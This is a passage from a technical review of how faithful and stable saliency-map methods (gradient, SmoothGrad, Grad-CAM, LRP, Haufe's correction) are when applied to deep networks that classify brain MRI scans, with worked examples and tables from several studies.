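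The starting weights decide which solution the network reaches. Because the two inputs are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If they start at *a* and *b*, training ends at

$$w_A = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}, \qquad w_B = \frac{1 - a + b}{2}$$

A network that starts at (0.9, −0.3) ends at (1.1, −0.1), while one that starts at (−0.4, 0.8) ends at (−0.1, 1.1). Both networks give each real person the same score, but their gradient maps rank the regions in opposite orders and give each region opposite signs. Both maps are faithful, because altering A alone in a scan would change the first network's score a lot and the second's only slightly, in the opposite direction.

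A network may use only one of two regions even if they are not perfectly redundant, as real regions never are. Suppose two regions each differ between patients and controls by half a standard deviation, and the correlation between them within each group is 0.8. The best classifier based on one region is right 59.9% of the time, and the best classifier based on both is right 60.4% of the time. Adding the second region would correctly classify only one more person in 200, so a network trained on a small sample would gain little from using both. The maps of the seven schizophrenia classifiers may differ so much partly because the networks rely on different regions from correlated sets like this one.

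Training settings can reduce the disagreement. A penalty on large weights, which many researchers use to limit memorisation, shrinks the difference between $w_A$ and $w_B$ and pulls both towards 0.5. This makes the maps more stable by changing the networks, without improving the attribution method. It may also make the networks perform worse. The review *Interpretable machine learning for dementia* reports that Tian and colleagues found a trade-off between the reliability of feature weights and performance in models that predict cognition.

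### Stability as a measure of quality

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, June 2026) nevertheless concluded that stability is the best available measure of a map's quality. It assessed seven measures on maps from eight attribution methods, across two prediction tasks and several network architectures. The structural scans came from UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, and ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease.

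The study compared each measure with three kinds of clinical evidence: voxel-based morphometry (a conventional analysis of differences in the amount of tissue at each voxel), associations with the volumes of brain regions, and the judgement of expert radiologists. Many widely used measures barely correlated with this evidence, and the network's architecture often distorted their scores. Only robustness, which the study defines as the stability of maps across random training initialisations, did well on all three comparisons. It was also less affected by architecture and needed reasonably little computing time.

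This is useful evidence that stable maps tend to be anatomically plausible, but much weaker evidence that they are faithful, because none of the three comparisons depends on what a particular network uses. In the two-region example, morphometry would find a difference in both A and B. A faithful map of a network that uses only A would match that result poorly, and it would change if the network were retrained and used B instead. A map that always marked both regions would match morphometry and remain stable. Redundancy alone can therefore make stability and agreement with morphometry correlate.

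For the same reason, the low correlations don't discredit the other measures. A perfect measure of faithfulness would give A's map the highest possible score, even though the map matches morphometry poorly. Thomas and colleagues found a similar opposition in functional MRI.

A method that always traces the same edges is the extreme case. Here are its maps of the two networks above, with A's value first, assuming that both regions have clear edges:

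| Method | First network | Second network | Same after retraining | Depends on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.1, −0.1 | −0.1, 1.1 | no | yes |
| Edge tracing | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | yes | no |

A saliency method that only traced edges would get a perfect score for stability, and its maps would also match morphometry, since both regions differ in patients. It would fail a randomisation test, because its maps would barely change when the network's weights were randomised. A stability score therefore means little unless the method has also passed that test.

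Stability is more useful for finding out where information about the diagnosis lies. Whether one network happens to rely more on A or B is then unwanted variation, which averaging over many networks reduces. If the starting weights in the example come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the final $w_A$ has a standard deviation of 0.71 around its average of 0.5. For the average of ten networks, this falls to 0.22. The averaged map would usually mark both regions, although it might not describe any of the ten networks well.

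*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a set of recommendations for medical AI, advises training several versions of a network with different seeds and different subsets of the data. Schizophrenia researchers could add the shuffled labels of Adebayo and colleagues by training, for example, ten networks on the true diagnoses and ten on shuffled ones, then comparing their maps for the same held-out scans. Suppose the maps from the first ten networks correlate with one another at 0.70 on average. If they also correlate with the maps from the shuffled networks at 0.65, most of the stability comes from the anatomy of the scans, the architecture or the attribution method. If they correlate with the shuffled networks' maps at only 0.10, the first ten networks have consistently learned something associated with the diagnosis. It could still be a confound, such as head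 movement, which all ten could learn equally well.

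## Predicting brain measurements whose location is known

Randomising or retraining a network can't show whether a saliency map marks the right part of the brain. To check this, researchers need a network that has to get its information from a known location. Siegel and colleagues trained such networks on about 45,000 structural scans from UK Biobank. They found that Grad-CAM often missed the right region, LRP regularly marked wrong ones, and SmoothGrad was usually accurate.

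They posted the work as a preprint in August 2025, and there doesn't seem to be a journal version yet. The University of Tübingen's project *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, which runs from January 2026 to December 2028, will extend this kind of test to more architectures and clinical patterns.

### Building a target with a single location

Other researchers had tested saliency maps by inserting artificial lesions into scans. Siegel and colleagues left the scans unaltered and changed what the network had to predict, because a network trained on altered images may learn only to detect the alteration.

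UK Biobank supplies hundreds of measurements of each person's brain, such as the volume of the left caudate or the thickness of a particular gyrus. Training a network to predict caudate volume and checking whether the map marks the caudate is not enough, because the sizes of different structures are correlated. People with large brains tend to have large caudates, and ageing shrinks many structures together. A network could therefore estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the size of the ventricles, and nobody could tell whether a map that marked the ventricles was faithful or wrong.

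To remove these shortcuts, they took measurements of other structures: 99 for targets deep in the brain and 444 for targets in the cortex. They deleted every measurement of the target structure itself, on both sides of the brain. Principal component analysis then condensed the rest into components, which are weighted sums that capture the main ways in which brains differ, such as overall size. Finally, they predicted the target from the first *K* components by linear regression and kept what the regression could not explain:

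$$y_i = b_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k\, p_{ik} + r_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the caudate volume of person *i*, $p_{ik}$ is that person's value on component *k*, and the residual $r_i$ is the new target. If someone's caudate measures 4.2 cubic centimetres and the components predict 3.9, the network has to predict the remaining 0.3.

Siegel and colleagues chose *K* by eye. For increasing values of *K*, they mapped how strongly each voxel's brightness correlated with the corrected measure, and picked the value that best confined the correlation to the region being measured. This meant removing 15 to 55 components for volumes and 145 to 425 for cortical areas. With 425 components removed, the corrected measure is what remains of a gyrus's area after removing nearly everything the other cortical measurements can predict. They acknowledge that such measures are abstract and that their clinical meaning is uncertain.

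They then checked the location by blacking out the target region in every scan and training a new network on the altered scans. A network that had only seen whole brains might fail simply because the blacked-out region was unfamiliar, but a retrained network could learn to find the information elsewhere in the scan. The table gives R² (the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for) and the share of significantly correlated voxels that lay inside the target region after the correction.

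| Corrected target | R², whole scan | R², region blacked out | Correlated voxels inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left caudate, volume | 0.88 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Left putamen, brightness | 0.74 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Left hippocampus, volume | 0.72 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Right postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.51 | 0.00 | 60% |
| Left short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.27 | 0.00 | 52% |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.77 | 0.31 | 45% |

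Prediction accuracy collapsed for most targets, but the brain stem could still be predicted from other parts of the scan with an R² of 0.31. Siegel and colleagues attribute this to the brain stem's extensive connections and its large, well-defined shape. A saliency map for the brain stem that marked those other parts would therefore not necessarily be wrong.

The collapse matters because if the rest of the scan contains no information about the target, a network that predicts the target well must be using the region. The network may still use other voxels as suppressor variables, which help it interpret the region's signal, so a little saliency elsewhere could be faithful.

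It is less clear how precisely the test fixes the location, because the methods section gives the blacked-out margin around each region as 20 mm and the appendix gives it as 2 mm. If the margin was 20 mm, blacking out the caudate would also remove much of the nearby ventricle, putamen and thalamus, and the collapse would show only that the information lies somewhere in that neighbourhood.

### From one region to the whole brain

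Predicting ten corrected measures was the first of four stages, and the later stages used targets that more closely resemble a disease. The main experiments used a 3D version of ResNet-50.

For the second stage, Siegel and colleagues invented two "artificial diseases", each a combination of two corrected measures. A person had the first disease if their gyrus rectus area was above the 60th percentile and their caudate volume was at or below the 40th. The second disease combined a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. The researchers left out anyone between the 40th and 60th percentiles on either measure.

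If the two measures are unrelated, this rule keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of people and labels 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the original group as patients, which is a quarter of those kept. The actual figures were very close to this, with 64% of people kept and patients making up 25.3% and 24.8% of them. So the network could not infer one region from the other, and a faithful map should mark both. The classification accuracies of 83% and 80% are only 8 and 5 percentage points above the 75% that calling everyone healthy would achieve.

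The third stage used a real abnormality called white matter hyperintensities. These bright spots become more common with age and are associated with stroke and dementia. The network predicted their total volume from a type of scan called FLAIR, with an R² of 0.93. Software had already outlined each person's spots, so the correct location was known and differed from person to person. The blackout test covered only the single-region measures, so this network could in principle have used something else that accompanies the spots, such as enlarged ventricles.

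In the last stage, the network estimated people's age, a task for which no correct map exists. Siegel and colleagues ranked 101 brain regions by saliency and compared the top 17 with 17 structures that an earlier meta-analysis had linked to ageing. They describe this as a plausibility check. A random ranking would match about 17% of those structures on average.

### Where the maps pointed

Siegel and colleagues scored the maps in several ways, including mass accuracy, for which they used a mask of the target region plus a 2 mm margin. This mask is much stricter than the whole-brain mask that Jelitzki and colleagues used. If the network depended on the caudate, a map that marked only the cerebellum would score 100% with the whole-brain mask but 0% with the stricter one.

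They also counted hits and false positives. A map scored a hit if the correct region was among the three with the highest saliency, which a random ranking of 101 regions would achieve about 3% of the time. It counted as a false positive if any place more than 2 cm from the target had a higher value than 99% of the voxels in and around the target. The table shows both rates. The LRP column gives the lowest and highest rates among four variants.

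| Corrected target | Grad-CAM hits | SmoothGrad hits | LRP false positives | SmoothGrad false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
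| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

Grad-CAM's results are erratic. It found the caudate in most people but almost never found the nearby putamen. The network predicted both measures well, so poor prediction does not explain the difference.

Coarse resolution is a likely reason for the misses, so Siegel and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM from earlier layers, which have finer grids. The average hit rate over the eight targets fell from 38% at the last layer to 23%, 14% and 2.5% at successively earlier ones. But one step back from the last group of layers, the hit rate for the hippocampus rose from 6% to 65%, while the rate for the caudate fell from 84% to 8%. The best layer therefore depends on where the signal is, which a schizophrenia researcher doesn't know.

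The sign of the slopes may explain some of the complete failures. Suppose a network's output depends only on *a*, the activity of one cell in the last layer that covers the putamen, and equals *S* = 5 − 2*a*. The slope is −2, so the weighted value −2*a* is negative and Grad-CAM replaces it with zero. The putamen would then be blank in everyone's map. Another training run might produce a network that represents the same measure with a positive slope, and Grad-CAM would then highlight the putamen. Siegel and colleagues took absolute values before scoring the maps, but this can't restore values that Grad-CAM has already set to zero. None of the Grad-CAM variants they describe reverses the sign, so this explanation is still possible. It would be easy to test, and it matters for schizophrenia networks with a single output because they can also encode evidence with a negative slope.

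A scan counts as a false positive if even one distant voxel scores higher than almost all the voxels near the target. The 99% rate for the short insular gyrus therefore means that nearly every scan had at least one such voxel, not that 99% of the map was wrong. Someone reading such a map would probably still report the distant place as important. LRP's maps often showed widespread patterns on both sides of the brain, which a reader could easily mistake for the distributed effects of a disease.

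SmoothGrad's worst result, 22% for the postcentral gyrus, may partly be due to the correction, which localised the signal less well there than for the caudate. Only 60% of the voxels correlated with that target lay inside the region. The share was even lower for the short insular gyrus, at 52%, but SmoothGrad's rate there was only 4%.

SmoothGrad also had significantly higher mass accuracy than every version of LRP and Grad-CAM, averaged over the tasks. It was the best method for locating the white matter lesions, though its maps of individual people were less sharp for lesions than for single regions. The same pattern appeared when Siegel and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121, a network with a different arrangement of connections.

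### LRP's simplest rule did well

The LRP variants that failed combine several rules, which LRP's developers recommend because it gives better results on photographs. Siegel and colleagues point out that input times gradient, which is equivalent to LRP's most basic sharing rule, performed strongly. The failures of the combined variants therefore don't rule out LRP as a whole for brain scans.

In the middle layers, two of those variants share a unit's score among its positive contributions only. The other two give the positive contributions twice the score in total and the negative ones minus the score. Both rules can highlight a voxel that has no effect. For example, suppose a unit adds three inputs, *A*, −*A* and *B*. The voxel *A* reaches the unit by two routes that cancel, so the unit's value is always *B*. With *A* = 5 and *B* = 3, the unit has a score of 3 to pass on.

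| Sharing rule | Score for *A* | Score for *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0 | 3 |
| Positive contributions doubled | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Positive contributions only | 1.875 | 1.125 |

All three rules conserve the total of 3, but only the basic rule assigns *A* a score of zero. If only positive contributions count, the irrelevant voxel scores higher than the relevant one.

Siegel and colleagues suggest that this loss of negative contributions is one of three possible causes, which they haven't yet separated. These rules may also shift scores towards sharp boundaries between fluid and tissue, and unusually bright or dark voxels may magnify the scores passed back to them.

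Each of the two main variants also had a "flat" version, which differs only in the first layer, where it spreads the score evenly over the voxels beneath a filter, regardless of their brightness. The flat version had a lower false-positive rate in all 16 comparisons (two variants on eight targets). This suggests that contrast in the scan causes some of the false positives. It can't cause all of them, because the flat versions still had false-positive rates of 86% and 94% for the short insular gyrus.

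Siegel and colleagues recommend treating LRP as provisional until someone develops LRP rules for brain scans. They prefer SmoothGrad to input times gradient partly because the latter measures contributions relative to an input of zero, which they say represents tissue outside the brain or an artefact. But they subtracted an average brightness of about 233 from every voxel when preparing the scans, so zero represented that average brightness and the background was about −0.56. Their reason therefore doesn't hold, although the choice of zero is still arbitrary, as they argue.

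In the functional MRI experiment by Thomas and colleagues, input times gradient was also among the more faithful methods, but SmoothGrad was not. The two results are compatible, because a method can highlight the right region without correctly ranking the voxels inside it. SmoothGrad is therefore a less obvious choice for estimating how much each voxel contributed.

### Two accounts of the ventricles in multiple sclerosis

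Siegel and colleagues produced their contradictory maps of multiple sclerosis with a single network that estimates age. They applied it to 142 patients and to controls matched on age, sex, education, income, neighbourhood deprivation and genetic background. Such networks often overestimate the age of people with neurological diseases, and researchers use saliency maps to find out why.

LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation gave the area around the ventricles higher values in patients than in controls. This suggests that the network wrongly treated the patients' enlarged ventricles as a sign of age. SmoothGrad, DeepLift and input times gradient gave the same area lower values in patients, as if the network had learned to give less weight to enlargement caused by disease. A second network, trained with different starting weights and a different order of scans, showed the same split between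 methods.

The tests with known locations favour SmoothGrad's map where the methods disagree, because Grad-CAM and LRP both failed those tests and LRP tended to mark high-contrast structures such as the ventricles. But saturation could also have made SmoothGrad's map wrong here, if the estimated age levels off once the ventricles are very large.

DeepLift's agreement with SmoothGrad counts against this explanation, because DeepLift compares the scan with a reference image and can detect a contribution even where the slope is zero. A direct test would be to replace the ventricles in patients' scans with those of matched controls and check whether the estimated age falls. It would be hard to avoid creating unnatural edges, but the result would not depend on any saliency method.

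The same uncertainty applies to some published findings. In *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025) applied LRP to networks that estimate age, using scans of 1,855 people. The strongest correlation was between the volume of the ventricles and their LRP scores (*r* = 0.69). They concluded that their networks took many known ageing processes into account.

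The networks may well have used the ventricles, which grow with age, but the correlation is weaker evidence of this than it seems, even apart from LRP's false positives. LRP conserves the network's score, and Hofmann and colleagues fixed the constant term of the output at the average age. The values in a person's map should therefore add up to roughly that person's predicted age minus the average age. Even a useless method that divided this total equally among all regions would give every region a higher score in people with higher predicted ages. Each region's scores would then correlate with anything that changes with age, including ventricle volume.

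Their test of perivascular spaces, small fluid-filled channels around blood vessels, largely avoided this problem because it compared different voxels within the same person. It did not show that the networks consistently used this feature, although it is also associated with age.

### Photographs reverse the ranking

Siegel and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call a domain mismatch between brain scans and the photographs on which researchers developed and tuned Grad-CAM and LRP. Grad-CAM relies on a network building objects out of simpler parts and representing whole objects in its last layers. That makes sense for a dog, which has ears and legs, but a white matter lesion may be just a cluster of unusually bright voxels. Grad-CAM also needs objects large enough to show up on a coarse grid. LRP's recommended rules produce maps with clear outlines, which suit photographs but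 may shift scores towards irrelevant edges in a brain scan.

To test this idea, they applied the same methods to a two-dimensional ResNet-50 that classifies photographs. They scored the maps against 7,769 outlines of the labelled objects, after excluding objects that filled more than half the picture. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM doing well and SmoothGrad doing worse.

The reversal explains how methods with a good reputation could perform so badly on scans, but the two tests differ in more than the type of image. An outline of a dog shows where the dog is, but the network might recognise it from its head alone, or from the grass around it. For the photographs, Siegel and colleagues had no equivalent of blacking out the region and retraining the network. High mass accuracy on photographs is therefore better evidence that a map is plausible than that it is faithful to what the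 network used.

They also discarded negative values in the photograph maps but took absolute values in the brain maps, and most of the brain networks predicted a quantity instead of a category. Any of these differences could affect the ranking. But several versions of LRP also beat gradient methods in the blurring test by Binder and colleagues, which used no outlines, so LRP's advantage on photographs probably doesn't come only from scoring maps against object outlines.

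The domain mismatch explanation is plausible, but whatever the cause, a method's success on photographs is poor evidence that it will find the right part of a brain scan.

### How much carries over to schizophrenia

The networks that predicted the volume and brightness of deep structures were trained on 36,608 scans, while the schizophrenia networks of Jelitzki and colleagues were trained on about 154. Because of this difference, SmoothGrad may not work as well on a schizophrenia classifier.

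Low accuracy alone may not be the obstacle. An AUC of 0.80, the middle of the range for the seven schizophrenia networks, corresponds to a difference of *d* = 1.19 standard deviations between the scores of patients and controls, if the scores follow bell curves with equal spread. For equal groups, the share of variation that this explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2+4} = \frac{1.42}{5.42} \approx 0.26$$

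This is almost the same as the R² of 0.27 for the thickness of the short insular gyrus, a target that SmoothGrad found 99% of the time. But the network predicting thickness learned a weak signal from tens of thousands of people. A network trained on 154 people may behave as it does largely because of peculiarities in their brains, and a faithful map would show those too.

A bigger difference from schizophrenia is that the signal came from only one region for each corrected target and two for each artificial disease. In schizophrenia, the cortex is slightly thinner almost everywhere, and the affected regions vary together. The correction removed this kind of shared variation. The experiments therefore show that SmoothGrad can find an isolated signal, but they provide much less evidence about how it would divide saliency among dozens of regions that carry overlapping information.

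The processing of the maps also favours compact signals. Siegel and colleagues smoothed each map and then set everything below its 99th percentile to zero, which can greatly increase mass accuracy. Suppose a map has 1,000 voxels, with a value of 10 in each of the 10 target voxels and a noise value of 1 in the other 990. Its mass accuracy is 100/1,090, or 9%. Keeping only the top 1% of voxels raises it to 100%.

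In nearly all cases, the 99% cut-off gave better scores than the lower cut-offs tested. Choosing the best cut-off separately for each task and method hardly changed the ranking, so using 99% throughout didn't create SmoothGrad's lead. But with that cut-off, the published scores describe only the peaks of the maps.

In a scan of 182 × 218 × 182 voxels, the top 1% is about 72 cubic centimetres if the background is included. That is more than enough to cover a caudate but far too little to cover the entire cortex. If a schizophrenia network used 60 regions about equally, small differences and noise would determine which of them appeared in the top 1%. The resulting map could highlight only a few regions even though the network used all 60.

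The tests also can't support claims about one side of the brain, such as the right frontal lobe. When Siegel and colleagues ranked regions for the ageing comparison, they kept only the higher-scoring region of each left-right pair, and they used the same ranking procedure to count hits. If they merged the sides there too, a map that marked the right caudate would have counted as a hit for the left one.

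The evidence against Grad-CAM carries over to schizophrenia classifiers better than the evidence for SmoothGrad, because the test conditions were favourable. The networks had plenty of data, the signal was in one place, and the scans came from a single model of scanner. Even so, Grad-CAM missed the putamen and the short insular gyrus in practically everyone. Jelitzki and colleagues also used Grad-CAM on the last layer, and the regions it highlighted in their ResNet18 network included the right putamen and insula. Those regions could still be important to that network, but the Grad-CAM result is not good evidence that they are, because the method missed them in networks that certainly depended on them.

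Their networks differ from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, so it would be better to test their networks directly. One could take the pretrained layers of BrainID and ResNet18, add new final layers as Jelitzki and colleagues did, and train the resulting networks to predict corrected caudate or putamen measures from UK Biobank scans at 2 mm resolution. Repeating this with 150, 1,500 and 15,000 training scans would show how much data each attribution method needs. If a network couldn't learn any of the targets from 150 scans, the test at that size would be uninformative, and researchers would need a stronger signal whose location they control.

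## Artificial lesions, and voxels that help without carrying information about the disease

Researchers who draw artificial lesions into healthy brain scans can control the strength and location of the signal. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, used such lesions to score seven attribution methods. They also tested whether a network's pre-training affects the saliency maps. This matters for schizophrenia because five of the seven networks of Jelitzki and colleagues were pre-trained on other tasks.

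### Round and irregular lesions

Oliveira and colleagues took flat slices from the T1-weighted scans of 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection. To make lesions, they blurred random noise, turned it into separate blobs and sorted the blobs by compactness:

$$c = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

Here *A* is a blob's area and *p* is its perimeter. A circle has a compactness of 1, a square has 0.79, and a strip ten times as long as it is wide has 0.26. Blobs above 0.8 counted as regular and blobs below 0.4 as irregular. Each slice received three to five whitish lesions at random places in the brain, either all regular or all irregular, and the network had to tell which.

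The lesions imitate white matter hyperintensities, although real ones usually look dark on T1-weighted scans. The distinction between round and irregular lesions has no medical meaning. Oliveira and colleagues chose it over telling healthy brains from damaged ones because nobody could say what a correct map should mark in a healthy brain.

They used two versions of VGG-16, a standard network for classifying photographs. One was pretrained to classify ordinary photographs and the other to tell women's brain slices from men's. They then retrained one to five of the network's five convolutional blocks on the lesions and left the others unchanged. For each setting, they trained 15 copies and kept the most accurate. Accuracy exceeded 90% except when they retrained only the first block. The versions pretrained on photographs were more accurate.

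To score a map, they counted the lesion pixels in the slice, took the same number of pixels with the highest saliency, and calculated what share of these lay inside the lesions. They did this for 2,371 slices that all the networks had classified correctly.

When Oliveira and colleagues retrained only one or two blocks, the networks that started from photographs had worse maps than those that started from brain slices, with every attribution method. More accurate networks generally had better maps, so they also compared networks of similar accuracy, and starting from brain slices still gave better maps throughout. This is some reason to trust the maps of BrainID, which learned from synthetic brain images, more than those of ResNet18, which learned from videos. The evidence is weak, though, because they did not test Grad-CAM.

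The scores also varied widely from slice to slice. Even when the network was accurate, the same method could produce a very good map for one slice and a very poor one for another. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that any one patient's map is accurate.

Most maps missed some of the lesions, but this isn't necessarily an error. All the lesions in a slice are of the same kind, so a network can classify the slice from one of them. If a slice has four lesions of equal size and the network uses only one, a perfectly faithful map could score as low as 25%.

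For comparison, Oliveira and colleagues scored maps from an untrained network and from two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, which don't use a network. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen repeated the comparison with edge filters in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), using a small convolutional network and a smaller version of the benchmark, with 7,500 slices of 128 × 128 pixels. The table gives the average mass accuracy of their maps, with the lesions as the mask. The last column counts only values above 0.9, on a scale where each map's highest possible value is 1.

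| Map | Whole map | Values above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 11% | 46% |
| Gradient SHAP | 10% | 45% |
| DeepLift | 10% | 43% |
| Gradient | 7% | 20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 7% | 20% |
| Sobel filter | 5% | 0% |
| Laplace filter | 4% | 0% |

All five attribution methods beat the edge filters, but across the whole map, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did so only narrowly. Even with integrated gradients, 89% of the map's intensity was outside the lesions. Its strongest values fell inside lesions much more often on average, but the standard deviation was 43 percentage points, so nearly all of them must have been inside lesions in some slices and nearly none in others.

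### The same lesions on two backgrounds

An earlier experiment shows that a saliency method's score depends on what surrounds the lesion. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, placed identical pairs of small round lesions on brain slices and on smooth random noise cut to the shape of a brain. The network distinguished images with lesions from images without them with 94% accuracy on brain slices and 98% on noise.

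The plain gradient scored fairly well on both backgrounds. The basic version of LRP did well on brain slices but worse on noise. PatternNet, which is designed to ignore distracting noise, did better on noise. Budding and colleagues changed only the background, so a ranking of methods from one kind of image may not hold for another.

The gradient and LRP also marked nonexistent lesions in some of the lesion-free images, mostly on brain slices. If a patch of healthy tissue already looks a little like a lesion, a slight change there could push the network towards the wrong answer. The gradient map would then correctly show that the network is sensitive to that patch, but a reader could mistake the patch for a lesion.

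### How an unaffected region can improve a prediction

Some of the intensity outside the lesions may be faithful for another reason. An input that carries no information about the diagnosis can still help a network if it cancels noise in a second input. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. It differs from a confound, which predicts the diagnosis by itself.

Oliveira and colleagues expected the healthy tissue around a lesion to act as a suppressor, because it could help the network subtract the brain tissue that shows through the lesion. It is unclear how often this happens in their images. They describe multiplying the lesions with the slice, which would leave traces of the tissue inside each lesion. But Gjølbye and colleagues give this formula for the same benchmark:

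$$X = (1 - L)\,B + 0.5\,L$$

*B* is the brightness of the healthy slice and *L* is the lesion mask. At a lesion's centre, *L* should be about 1, which makes *X* about 0.5 whatever the tissue looked like. Only the blurred rim would mix lesion and healthy tissue, so the network would have little tissue brightness to cancel.

Two inputs are enough to show the problem exactly. Suppose

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

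where *z* is the disease signal, with variance 1, and *d* is unrelated variation, with variance 4. For example, $x_1$ could be the size of a region that the illness affects and $x_2$ the size of a region that it leaves alone, if both also vary with the size of the head. The share of *z* that each input explains by itself is its squared correlation with *z*:

$$R^2(x_1) = \frac{1^2}{5 \times 1} = 0.20, \qquad R^2(x_2) = \frac{0^2}{4 \times 1} = 0$$

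The second input is useless on its own, but subtracting it from the first gives the disease signal exactly, because $x_1 - x_2 = z$. The best model is *S* = $x_1 - x_2$, and its gradient is (1, −1). A saliency map that drops the sign gives both regions the same importance. SmoothGrad returns the same values as the plain gradient, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

Input times gradient can reverse the roles of the two regions. For example, two people can have the same disease signal, *z* = 1, but different values of *d*. If the first has *d* = 3, the affected and unaffected regions have inputs of 4 and 3, which contribute 4 and −3 to the score. If the second has *d* = −3, the inputs are −2 and −3, and they contribute −2 and 3. Both people have a score of 1, but the second person's map makes the unaffected region look like evidence for illness and the affected region like evidence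 against it.

Real regions never share their unrelated variation perfectly. Suppose the second input also contains independent noise with variance 1. The best model then gives it a weight of −0.8 relative to a weight of 1 for $x_1$, and explains 56% of *z*, still far above the 20% from $x_1$ alone. If the extra noise has a variance of 16, the relative weight shrinks to −0.2 and the model explains only 24%. Suppressors therefore matter most among regions that vary closely together, as many brain regions do.

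### Haufe's correction

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed a way to keep suppressors out of the map of a linear model. Instead of the weights *w*, one maps the covariance of each input with the model's output. This equals the covariance matrix of the inputs multiplied by the weights:

$$a = \Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

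The general formula also divides by the variance of the output, which is 1 here. The suppressor disappears because the output equals *z*, which is unrelated to $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who needs to know where a function originates. A map with the values (1, −1) could lead the surgeon to the wrong place.

The correction works perfectly only if the model has removed the noise. Suppose a badly trained model ignores $x_2$ and outputs $x_1$. Its weights are (1, 0), and the corrected values are (5, 4). The second region gets a high value even though it carries no information about the disease and the model doesn't use it. The schizophrenia networks are far from perfect, so the correction could introduce false regions as well as remove them.

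At the other extreme, the correction can make the model unnecessary. Gjølbye and colleagues note that it removes suppressors completely for linear discriminant analysis, a classic classifier whose weights are

$$w = \Sigma_x^{-1}(\mu_{\text{patients}} - \mu_{\text{controls}})$$

where μ stands for the average scan of each group. Multiplying these weights by $\Sigma_x$ leaves the average patient scan minus the average control scan. Anyone can calculate that difference without training a classifier.

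### Should a map mark a suppressor?

Stefan Haufe, a co-author of both lesion studies, and several colleagues have argued that a correct explanation should leave $x_2$ unmarked. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) state the criterion formally in *XAI-TRIS*. An input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the answer, or if the researchers built such an association into the data. They reason that people who read a saliency map usually assume a marked region is related to the disease, so a marked suppressor would mislead them.

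On the other view, a map of the network must mark $x_2$, because the network uses it. Raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the score by 1. Replacing $x_2$ with its average in every scan would reduce the share of *z* that the model explains from 100% to 20%. If an image artefact made the second region look larger in one patient and the network missed the diagnosis because of it, an engineer looking for the cause would need a map that marks that region, but the corrected map would leave it blank.

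A third input shows that the two sides want maps of different things. Let $x_3 = z + e$, where *e* is independent noise with variance 1, and keep the model as $x_1 - x_2$. The disease affects the third region, but the model doesn't need it.

| Input | Gradient | Covariance with output | Does changing it change the score? | Is it informative by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = z + d$ | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
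| $x_2 = d$ | −1 | 0 | yes | no |
| $x_3 = z + e$ | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

The gradient column matches what the model uses, so a researcher who wants to check a network for errors needs that map. The covariance column matches where information about the disease lies, which is what a researcher looking for affected regions needs. Both maps are correct as long as their captions aren't swapped. Haufe's side is right that most people reading a map of schizophrenia want the covariance version. But a method that marks $x_3$ can't be described as showing how this network reached its decision.

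One of the tasks in *XAI-TRIS* shows that the criterion of statistical association also has a problem. Each image contains a T-shape and an L-shape, and either can be brighter or darker than the background. In one class both are bright or both are dark, and in the other one is bright and one is dark, so the combination determines the class. The T is bright in half the images of each class, so its brightness alone has no association with the class, and the same is true of the L.

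Testing one input at a time would therefore treat both shapes like suppressors, although a map should include them. Clark and colleagues can count the shapes as important because they made the images. In real scans of people with schizophrenia, nobody knows beforehand which regions are important, so a region that matters only in combination with another could look exactly like a suppressor.

The other experiments in *XAI-TRIS* suggest that suppressors distort maps in practice. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 small images for each task, with the shapes on a background of either independent or smoothed noise. When the noise is smoothed, the noise just outside a shape resembles the noise inside it, so a network can use the outside pixels to cancel the noise inside. They tested sixteen attribution methods, and most maps became less accurate on the smoothed background. On that background,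 the Laplace edge filter beat nearly all of the methods in two of the four tasks.

Suppressors may not be the only cause. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes separately for each background, and in three of the four tasks they used a weaker signal with smoothed noise. Smoothed noise also has few sharp edges of its own, which made the shapes easy for the edge filter to detect. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the shapes in one of the tasks were much more visible than most objects of interest would be in practice.

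### What retraining without a region can't rule out

Suppressors also limit what Siegel and colleagues could conclude from blacking out a target region and retraining. In the example with two inputs, the same test would give:

| Inputs available to the new model | Share of *z* explained |
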